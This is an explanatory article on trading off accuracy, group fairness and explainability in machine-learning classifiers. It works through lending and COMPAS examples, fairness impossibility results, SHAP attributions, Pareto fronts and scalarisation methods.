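# Optimising machine-learning models for accuracy, fairness and explainability at once: the methods and their trade-offs

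## What is being optimised, and how is each goal measured?

A machine-learning classifier learns from records of past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use classifiers to inform decisions about people. Besides correct predictions, they usually want the model to treat men and women, or different racial groups, alike, and they want someone to be able to explain why it turned a particular person down. Choosing a model with all these aims in mind is a problem in multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with goals that may conflict.

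In lending, the law imposes some of these aims. US creditors who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that these must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored. A 2026 rule loosened the law on group differences by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination. That test concerns a practice's effect on a group, whatever the lender intended. The ban on openly treating groups differently remains, as does the duty to give reasons.

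### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 each from groups A and B. The characteristic that defines the groups, say sex, is the protected attribute. The true label is positive for a borrower who repaid. Sixty people in group A repaid and 40 in group B did, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 40%.

The bank's model takes a borrower's features (income, missed payments, years in the current job) and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance of repayment. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a loss small. A common choice is the log loss, which is −ln(score) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − score) for one who defaulted. For a borrower who repaid, the loss is 0.11 if the score was 0.9 and 0.92 if it was 0.4. The sum over all training records is the empirical risk. Learning algorithms often minimise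 this sum plus a weighted penalty on the model's complexity. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is already a simple scalarisation, a way of combining two goals into one number.

The bank turns scores into decisions with a threshold, here approving anyone who scores above 0.5. The log loss changes smoothly as the model changes, but decisions switch abruptly, and most tiny adjustments to the model change no decisions. The number of correct decisions therefore gives a gradient-based training method no direction in which to adjust the model. The log loss serves as a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the quantity the bank cares about. Fairness measures that count decisions have the same problem, so most training methods that aim at fairness need a surrogate for those too.

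With its threshold in place, the model sorts the 200 borrowers like this:

| | Repaid, approved (true positive) | Repaid, refused (false negative) | Defaulted, approved (false positive) | Defaulted, refused (true negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Group B | 26 | 14 | 9 | 51 |

These counts make up the confusion matrix, and nearly every metric in the field is a ratio of some of them. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (48 + 30 + 26 + 51) / 200 = 0.775. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives over both groups. Here it is 148/193, or about 0.77. F1 leaves out the true negatives, which suits problems where positives are rare but can give a poor model a high score elsewhere. A bank that approved all 200 people would have an accuracy of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.67. AUC, which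 needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. All three metrics measure utility, meaning how well the model predicts.

### Gaps between the groups

The model approves 58% of group A and 35% of group B. The difference, 0.23, is the statistical parity gap, which many papers call the demographic parity gap. It does not depend on who repaid. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) relates the idea to the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule tests the ratio of the rates rather than their difference, and the bank's ratio of 35/58, or 0.60, would fail.

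*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalised odds as requiring the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. The bank approves 48 of the 60 people in group A who repaid (0.80) and 26 of the 40 in group B (0.65), a difference of 0.15. It approves 10 of the 40 defaulters in group A (0.25) and 9 of the 60 in group B (0.15), a difference of 0.10. Some papers report the larger difference as the equalised odds gap and others report the average, so two published gaps may not be comparable. The difference in true-positive rates alone is the equal opportunity gap. Hardt and colleagues motivate equal opportunity with the example of lending, where people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting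 one.

They also give two objections to statistical parity. A bank could satisfy it by picking good borrowers in one group and picking at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Parity also rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, which bears on whether fairness must reduce accuracy. If closing these gaps were the only goal, a bank could bring them all to zero by approving everybody.

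### Why the fairness metrics conflict

If the bank achieves equalised odds, with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups, a group with base rate p has an approval rate of p·t + (1 − p)·f. The parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, is therefore (t − f) times the difference in their base rates. With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and base rates of 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.12. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as good borrowers, so the model is useless.

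The best-known conflict came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that, given the data, they had to come together. Write PPV for the share of positive predictions that prove right, FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, and p for the base rate. Then, within any group,

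FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If positive predictive value is the same in two groups and the base rate is not, the false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be the same. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. The same effect appears in a lending example with 100 applicants per group, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. If the bank approves 80% of those who would repay, and 80% of approved applicants repay in each group, it approves 48 good borrowers and 12 defaulters in group A, and 32 and 8 in group B. The false-positive rates are then 30% and 13%, and no model can equalise them while both groups keep the same approval rate among those who would repay and the same repayment rate among those approved.

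*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a parallel result for scores. It considers two conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group should turn out positive. Balance means that people with the same true label should have the same average score in every group. A score can meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The result also holds approximately, in that the data must come close to one of these two exceptions as the permitted violations shrink towards zero. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) restates an earlier finding that parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict pair by pair, and extends the question from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria. A designer who wants a "fair"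 model therefore has several goals even before considering accuracy or explainability.

The practical importance of this conflict is less settled. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that were approximately fair by several incompatible metrics, once they allowed small disparities. These results are consistent with the approximate theorem, which describes what happens as the slack goes to zero but not how much slack a given difference in base rates requires. In the parity formula above, for example, if the base rates were three points apart instead of twenty, the gap would be 0.018 instead of 0.12, and few people would object to that. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a calibrated score as having a total budget of unfairness that must be divided between the positive and the negative class.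 It also gives an example in which the conflict disappears when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no.

Another way to avoid the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV is to let the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to the decision rule, and finds rules that achieve both. By Chouldechova's identity, such a rule must make the groups' base rates equal, unless prediction is perfect. That may be an attractive aim for policy, but it is little help to a bank whose applicants have already repaid or defaulted, because their base rates can no longer change.

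### Three meanings of explainability

All the gaps so far measure outcome fairness, which judges a model from its predictions alone. Hardt and colleagues show what this can miss by constructing two scenarios in which scores, labels and groups have the same joint distribution, so no outcome metric can tell them apart. In one, the best score uses the protected attribute itself or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which happens to correlate with the group. Process fairness, also called procedural fairness, concerns how the model reaches its predictions. Assessing it requires some form of explanation, but "explainability" has at least three meanings.

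Explainability can mean that the model is simple enough to read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reserves the word interpretability for this, defining it as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A four-line scorecard is interpretable in this sense, but a large neural network is not. Researchers usually measure interpretability by the model's size, such as the number of features with a non-zero weight or the number of leaves in a decision tree.

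Explainability can also mean that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did in a particular case. The model itself can be opaque, because a separate method, the explainer, produces the explanation afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so faithfulness is rarely a problem for a model simple enough to read.

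Fairness of explanations can also mean that explanations are similar across groups, or that they are equally good whatever their content. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) illustrates the first version with two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it marks one down more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. For the second version, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explainers on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, and found quality gaps of up to 7% between groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) divides quality into accuracy, stability, consistency and sparsity, any of which can differ between groups. Explanation disparity is the general name for such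 differences.

Readability, faithful explanations and similar explanations across groups can easily occur without one another. A four-line scorecard that deducts points for a stand-in for sex is readable, and its arithmetic faithfully explains each refusal, but the explanations for men and women will differ. A neural network might give nearly identical explanations for both groups even though nobody can read the network and the explanations misdescribe it. So when a paper says that it optimises accuracy, fairness and explainability together, the first thing to check is what it means by explainability.

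### Feature attribution, SHAP and fidelity

Most work on explaining opaque models uses feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. LIME gets the scores by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the case being explained. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a jointly earned payoff among players.

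The players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. Start with none known, so that the prediction is the average one, and reveal the applicant's features one at a time, noting how much each moves the expected output. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For feature i among M features this gives

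φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

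For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the bank's score is 0.10 + 0.01 × income (in thousands) − 0.05 × missed payments + 0.02 × years in the job. The average applicant earns 40, has missed two payments and has been in the job for five years, and so scores 0.50. Someone with an income of 30, five missed payments and ten years in the job scores 0.35, and the bank refuses the application. SHAP gives −0.10 to income, −0.15 to missed payments and +0.10 to years in the job, which sum to the −0.15 difference from the average score, so missed payments are the main reason for the refusal.

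That reason depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the reference is instead the typical applicant just above the threshold, who earns 48, has missed two payments and has been in the job for two years, the scores become −0.18 for income, −0.15 for missed payments and +0.16 for years in the job. The main reason is now income, although the model has not changed. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of Regulation B gives comparisons with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score as acceptable examples.

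Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices. Another choice is what "known" means in v(S). One can fill in the unknown features from the general population, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features, and the two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

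Given this disagreement, researchers want a test of whether an explanation is right. The most common is fidelity, which measures how far the prediction moves when the features that the explanation scores highest are masked. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, define it as P(x) − P(x with the top-scored features masked), where P is the probability that the model gives to the true label. In their experiments, they mask only the top feature and record whether the prediction was right before and after. For the refused applicant, we can use the model's score for refusal, 0.65, as P. Resetting missed payments to the average lowers it to 0.50, so the fidelity is 0.15. If an explanation had ranked years in the job highest, its fidelity would be −0.10, because masking that feature raises the score for refusal to 0.75.

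Zhao and colleagues mask a feature by multiplying it by zero. This is reasonable if the data are standardised so that zero is the average, but with raw data it would give our applicant no income, a case the model may never have seen. Masking also tests only one kind of faithfulness. For example, a model might approve anyone with either a steady salary or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, the explanation "steady salary" fails the masking test, because the guarantor still secures approval. It passes the sufficiency test, which keeps only the named features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Shanklin and colleagues show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness (another name for the masking test) and a third criterion, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on the explanation's purpose.

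Fidelity has a second meaning in the literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Balagopalan and colleagues use the word for how often a simple imitation of a model gives the same output as the model. A high value on one measure does not imply a high or low value on the other.

### Comparing models on several goals

Suppose the bank has trained five models. Model 3 is the one whose decisions appear in the table above.

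| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Statistical parity gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. Model 2 dominates model 3 because it is slightly more accurate and has a much smaller gap, so a bank that cares only about these two goals has no reason to keep model 3. Among the other four models, higher accuracy always comes with a wider gap, so none dominates another. Models 1, 2, 4 and 5 form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other available model dominates. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

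In that definition, "available" means the models somebody has trained, so a better search might push the front outwards. The front also depends on the list of goals. If model 3 is a four-line scorecard and the others are neural networks, adding readability as a third goal puts model 3 back on the front. Measuring fairness by the equalised odds gap instead could also change which models are on it.

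Researchers often use the hypervolume to compare whole fronts, such as those of two training methods. They choose a reference point that is worse than the models of interest on every goal, say an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.30. Each model dominates a rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. The bank's front has a hypervolume of 0.045. Model 3 adds nothing to it because its rectangle lies inside model 2's. Karl and colleagues note that if one front is better than another in the sense of domination, it also has the larger hypervolume.

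When neither front dominates, the choice of reference point can determine which method scores higher. Suppose one method produces models 1 and 2 and another produces models 4 and 5. With the reference at an accuracy of 0.60, the second method scores higher, 0.038 to 0.028. If the reference accuracy is raised to 0.70 and the gap stays at 0.30, the first scores higher, 0.013 to 0.010. The units have a similar effect, since a goal that varies over a wide range can outweigh one that varies over a narrow range. Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1, and report that most studies in their field ignore the problem or handle it ad hoc.

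## Must group fairness cost accuracy?

Better training might push the bank's Pareto front outwards, but part of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness would remain because it depends on the base rates, how much the features reveal about each group and what the labels record.

### The errors that parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies exact statistical parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

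The proof starts from a single group. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would repay. If a model approves only 30 people, it must refuse at least 20 who would repay, whichever 30 it picks. If it approves 60, at least 10 of them will default. So a group's error rate is never smaller than the distance between its base rate and its approval rate. Under parity both groups have the same approval rate r. With error rates e and base rates p, this gives

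e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − r| + |r − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

The last step holds because going from p_A to p_B by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly.

Suppose the base rates of repayment are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and a bank can predict every repayment perfectly. It approves 50% of A and 30% of B, a parity gap of 0.2, and can close the gap only by making mistakes on purpose. If it approves 40% of each group, it refuses 10 good borrowers per 100 in A and accepts 10 defaulters per 100 in B. If it approves 30% of each, all the mistakes are in A, and at 50% they are all in B. In each case, the two groups' error rates sum to 0.2. With groups of equal size, overall error is therefore at least 0.1, so the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 90%.

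The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so overall error can be low even when one group's error is high. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, the bank can approve 50% of both groups and have an overall error of just 0.02, while one in five people in group B gets a loan and defaults on it. Zhao and Gordon also show that allowing a gap between the groups' approval rates lowers the minimum sum by the size of that gap. A permitted gap of 0.05 lowers it to 0.15, and a gap of 0.2 allows the perfect predictor.

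Requiring equalised odds does not reduce a perfect predictor's accuracy, because its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups, however far apart their base rates are. For a perfect predictor, whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on the fairness metric.

Real predictors are far from ideal, and for them the bound gives a minimum error but doesn't show how much accuracy they lose by moving towards parity. Zhao and Gordon ran an experiment on the Adult dataset, predicting from US census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197. An ordinary neural network already had a sum of 0.275, with a parity gap of 0.189. They then penalised the network whenever a second network could guess a person's sex from its embeddings. A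 moderate penalty cut the gap to 0.032 and raised overall error from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised overall error to 20.1%. The bound rose by just 0.004 between those two settings, so it cannot account for the extra errors, and the training method is the likelier cause.

### Why the best rule has a threshold for each group

To find how much accuracy an imperfect predictor loses under group fairness, we need the best classifier that the features allow. Let p be an applicant's true probability of repayment given their features. The model's score is only an estimate of p. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone with p above 0.5.

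Now suppose the bank must have the same approval rate in both groups. Within each group, it should approve the people with the highest p, because replacing an approved person with a refused one whose p is higher raises the expected number of correct decisions without changing the approval rate. The best rule is therefore a threshold on p in each group, and the bank only has to choose the shared approval rate.

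Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.6 in group B, which again gives base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and that the groups are the same size. The best rules are these:

| Limit on the parity gap | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 17% | 73.3% |
| Half the original gap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 44% | 27% | 72.8% |
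| No gap | 0.625 | 0.375 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 71.3% |

Full parity lowers accuracy by about two points here, compared with ten for the bank with perfect foresight. The thresholds move equally far from 0.5 because refusing someone with p = 0.625 lowers accuracy as much, on average, as approving someone with p = 0.375. If the last change in one group lowered accuracy more than the last change in the other, the bank could raise accuracy by moving the shared approval rate. According to the formula in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), each group's shift is inversely proportional to its share of the population, so the smaller group's threshold moves further.

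Halving the gap reduces accuracy only a quarter as much as closing it, because the first applicants whose decisions change are those with scores near 0.5, for whom either decision was almost equally likely to be right. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and the parity gap is always convex, so each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much accuracy as the last. They also show that a limit on the gap loses no accuracy if the most accurate classifier already meets it, and that the loss from a stricter limit depends on how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group.

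Their result covers the case where the classifier cannot see the protected attribute. Let q be the probability, given the other features, that an applicant belongs to group A. With equal-sized groups, the best rule approves when p > 0.5 + λ(q − 0.5), where λ sets how much weight parity gets. If the attribute is an input, q is always 0 or 1, and λ = 0.25 gives the thresholds in the last row of the table. If it is not, someone whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to A faces a threshold of 0.575, so the rule still adjusts for group, but less precisely. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such corrections to several protected attributes and shows that training with suitable weights on each person's errors gives the same classifier.

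Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the threshold result for bail decisions, where the model recommends detaining defendants whose risk is high enough. It holds for both statistical parity and equal false-positive rates, with different thresholds. They then estimated the effects of these constraints using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS dispute, with the share detained fixed at 30%. Compared with a single threshold for all defendants, they estimated that statistical parity would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. For equal false-positive rates, the figures were 7% and 14%. But the single threshold detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among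 those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress that a single risk threshold is itself a form of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Their estimates treat an arrest for a violent crime within two years as the true measure of who was dangerous. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the estimated trade-off is wrong, and the data cannot show by how much.

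Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider all possible decision rules, including random ones, and prove that every rule on the Pareto front applies a fixed threshold on p to each group. The theorem covers any fairness score built from one average per group, such as the approval rate, the true-positive rate or the average benefit people get from the decisions. Menon and Williamson had already dealt with partial fairness for the parity gap, so the main advance is the wider range of fairness measures.

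Some of the optimal rules select people below a threshold instead of above it. In one of their synthetic examples, treatment brings a benefit of 1 to people who have a disease and a harm of 1 to people who do not. The fairness score is the difference between the groups' average benefits. When the limit on that difference is tight, the best rule for one group treats only the people least likely to be ill. This makes the groups more equal by lowering one group's average benefit towards the other's, which few people would want. It cannot happen when the fairness score is the parity gap.

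The theorem also provides a benchmark, because the position of the front depends only on how p is distributed in each group and on the chosen payoffs and fairness score. One can estimate the front by trying a grid of thresholds and keeping the rules that no other rule dominates. Wilms and Heitz did this on Adult, using a logistic regression trained without the protected attribute, and their front dominated that of a published method that builds fairness into training. The published method had no access to the attribute, yet it had shifted its approval threshold in opposite directions for the two groups. This complicates the ban on openly treating groups differently, and Wilms and Heitz ask whether a model whose decisions nearly match those of group-specific thresholds should also count as discriminatory. Their theorem does not extend to equalised odds, which needs two scores at once.

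### Groups the model knows less about

Parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups are the same size and 40% of each would repay. In group A, the features give half the people a repayment probability of 0.8 and the other half a probability of 0. In group B, they give everyone a probability of 0.4. The most accurate rule approves half of A and nobody in B. The Zhao–Gordon floor is zero, but the parity gap is 0.5. Approving half of group B at random closes the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy, and overall accuracy still falls from 75% to 70%.

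The bank could instead look for information that separates good borrowers from bad ones in group B, perhaps rent payments for people with no credit history. If the new feature works as well for B as the old ones do for A, accuracy in B rises from 60% to 90% and the parity gap disappears. In this example, fairness seemed to require lower accuracy only because the bank knew too little about group B. This assumes that the labels are correct for both groups, since otherwise the bank could not tell whether the new feature works.

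A decision-maker can also withhold information deliberately. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one who wants to release all white defendants. In their example, 20% of each group reoffends and the threshold for detention is 30%. The decision-maker sorts Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants go to jail.

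### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that half of each group would repay, but the labels record the judgement of a past loan officer who marked down 40% of the good borrowers in group B. The recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, as before. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves half of each group, so it has no parity gap. Measured against the records, it is wrong about 20% of group B, which is exactly the minimum the Zhao–Gordon bound allows. The bound still holds, but the errors it limits are now disagreements with the officer. A model that copies the officer scores 100% against the records but is right about only 90% of applicants.

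Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea in experiments where they controlled the amount of bias. True labels are rarely available, so they either simulated a dataset from scratch or took the COMPAS data, treated the recorded outcomes as true, and generated a second, biased set of labels. They trained on the biased labels, measured F1 against both sets, and measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' selection rates. The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 than the ordinary classifier on the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off, but they had higher F1 on the true labels, and their lead grew as the labels became more biased.

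The researchers make clear that they built the conditions for this result into the data. The true labels did not depend on the protected attribute, an assumption known as "we're all equal", and for COMPAS they had to subsample the test data to make it hold. These conditions do not guarantee the result, because a classifier that decides at random also satisfies parity, so a model can become fairer without becoming more accurate. When the researchers left the COMPAS base rates unequal, enforcing parity lowered F1 at lower levels of label bias and raised it only when the bias was severe.

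*ABCFair* (2024) reports similar evidence from real labels, including experiments on a school-performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each record. The researchers trained a range of fairness methods on the biased labels and averaged the results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, which casts doubt on benchmarks that have only one set of labels. These results come from one dataset, so they cannot show how common this pattern is.

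Recorded base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 are equally consistent with a real difference between the groups and with a prejudiced officer, so a team has to argue from how the labels were produced. Some correction methods depend on such an argument. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that true, unbiased labels exist and were altered by a labeller who may have been biased but otherwise aimed to be accurate. Under that assumption, training on the recorded labels with suitable weights on the examples is equivalent to training on the true labels.

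Bias can also enter through the choice of which cases get a label. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, which *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls the selective labels problem. A common correction gives more weight to borrowers who had a small chance of approval, because they represent the many similar applicants the bank refused. The smaller that chance, the more the results depend on a few people.

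Enforcing parity on a skewed sample can make a model unfair and less accurate. When Wick and colleagues made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data, but not in the test data, two of the fairness methods overcorrected, becoming unfair to the other group and losing accuracy. Only a method that enforced parity on a large set of unlabelled, unskewed records kept both its fairness and its F1. One of the two that failed was reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits these results and concludes that reweighing works against selection bias but not label bias, which is hard to reconcile with what Wick and colleagues report.

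### When there are only a few places

Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people. The strongest evidence that models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy comes from such cases. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four of them in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Three came from projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for US schools.

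| Setting | Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Poorer and richer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Not returning next year | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
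| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

They measured utility as precision (positive predictive value) and fairness as the ratio of recall (true-positive rate) between groups. The Zhao–Gordon floor does not apply because this fairness measure is equal opportunity, not statistical parity.

Their adjustment does not change the trained model. They rank people by score within each group and calculate, for each person, the share of the group's true positives found by that point in the list. They then fill the places in order of that share, starting with the lowest, which determines how many go to each group. To avoid overstating the method's performance, they set these numbers on one period's data, then retrained the model and tested the numbers on the next period's data.

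Before adjustment, every setting had large disparities. Recall was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas data, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced them, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. Tests for a difference in precision gave p-values between 0.47 and 0.84, but with only five to ten test periods per setting, these are weak evidence that the adjustment doesn't reduce precision. The small size of the changes is more persuasive. In Kansas, the result also held when the researchers varied the number of places and the share of Hispanic people in the population. Picking the best model separately for each group did no better than adjusting one good model, and it did worse for small groups, probably because of overfitting.

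Rodolfa and colleagues offer an explanation, which they did not test. When places are scarce, the people just above and just below the cut-off are all fairly likely to have the outcome, so exchanging some of them lowers precision only slightly. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 40 of them from one group to the other, and the people who lose a place have a 55% chance of the outcome while those who gain one have a 50% chance. On average, the programme then reaches two fewer people with the outcome, and precision falls by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect the loss to grow when a programme has more places, because equalising recall takes more exchanges further down the list, or when the features predict much less well for one group. In El Salvador the list covered about 3% of each year's pupils, whereas the Broward County calculation was based on detaining 30% of defendants.

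The result also depends on the labels, because recall counts only cases recorded as positive. In San Jose, a violation is recorded only if someone finds it. In Kansas, the label is a jail booking, which reflects what the police and courts did as well as what the person needed. If officers book Black residents more often than white residents in the same condition, a list with equal recall for bookings will not reach the same share of the people in each group who need care.

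## What is assumed when the goals are added together with weights?

A bank that accepts some trade-off between accuracy and fairness still has to train a model that makes the trade it wants. The usual way is to add the goals together. As Wei and Niethammer (2020) observe in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, most methods that build fairness into training minimise something of the form

error + λ × unfairness,

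where λ is a weight that somebody picks in advance. The algorithm accepts a little more error whenever the fall in unfairness, multiplied by λ, is larger. With λ = 0 the result is an ordinary model. The bank then raises λ, trains again, and after ten or twenty runs has a set of models to compare.

This weighted sum is the simplest scalarisation. It works well under four conditions, any of which can fail: the Pareto front has a suitable shape, the goals are on comparable scales, the person setting λ knows what it represents, and reducing the quantity that training minimises also improves the metric the bank cares about.

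### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the bank can choose among three classifiers. The last three columns show their weighted sums, each column using a different weight on error and putting the rest on the parity gap.

| Classifier | Error | Parity gap | Weight on error 0.5 | Weight on error 0.643 | Weight on error 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.120 |
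| B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.140 | 0.146 | 0.152 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.136 | 0.164 |

No classifier dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no choice of weights gives B the lowest weighted sum. A's sum is lower than B's when the weight on error is above 0.57, and C's is lower than B's when that weight is below 0.71, so at least one of them beats B at every weight.

A plot of the gap against error shows why. At B's error of 0.16, a straight line from A to C is at a gap of 0.092, below B's gap of 0.12. That point on the line therefore has a lower weighted sum than B whenever the gap has a positive weight. The point is 60% of the way from A to C, so its weighted sum is 40% of A's plus 60% of C's. An average cannot be lower than both of its numbers, so either A or C has a weighted sum at least as low as the point's, and therefore lower than B's.

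If a regulator tolerated gaps up to 0.15, B would be the bank's best choice. But a bank that raised λ step by step would see its model jump from A to C and might conclude that there was no model between them. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) study rules for choosing actions, such as whom to admit to a training programme. They want both the actions and their consequences to be fair while the total benefit stays high, and they also warn that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises.

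### Rules that can select B

The weighted Chebyshev rule compares each classifier with an ideal point made up of the best available value of each goal, here an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.02. It multiplies the classifier's distance from the ideal on each goal by that goal's weight, takes the larger product as the score, and selects the classifier with the lowest score. With weights of 0.6 on error and 0.4 on the gap, A scores 0.072 (from its gap), C scores 0.060 (from its error), and B scores 0.040. The rule selects B for any weight on error between 0.5 and 0.75.

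In a weighted sum, a very good value on one goal can make up for a poor value on the other. The Chebyshev rule counts only the worse of the two, which favours a model that is moderately good at both. Wei and Niethammer point out that the Chebyshev rule can reach any model on the front with some choice of weights, whatever the front's shape, and that it takes no more computation than a weighted sum.

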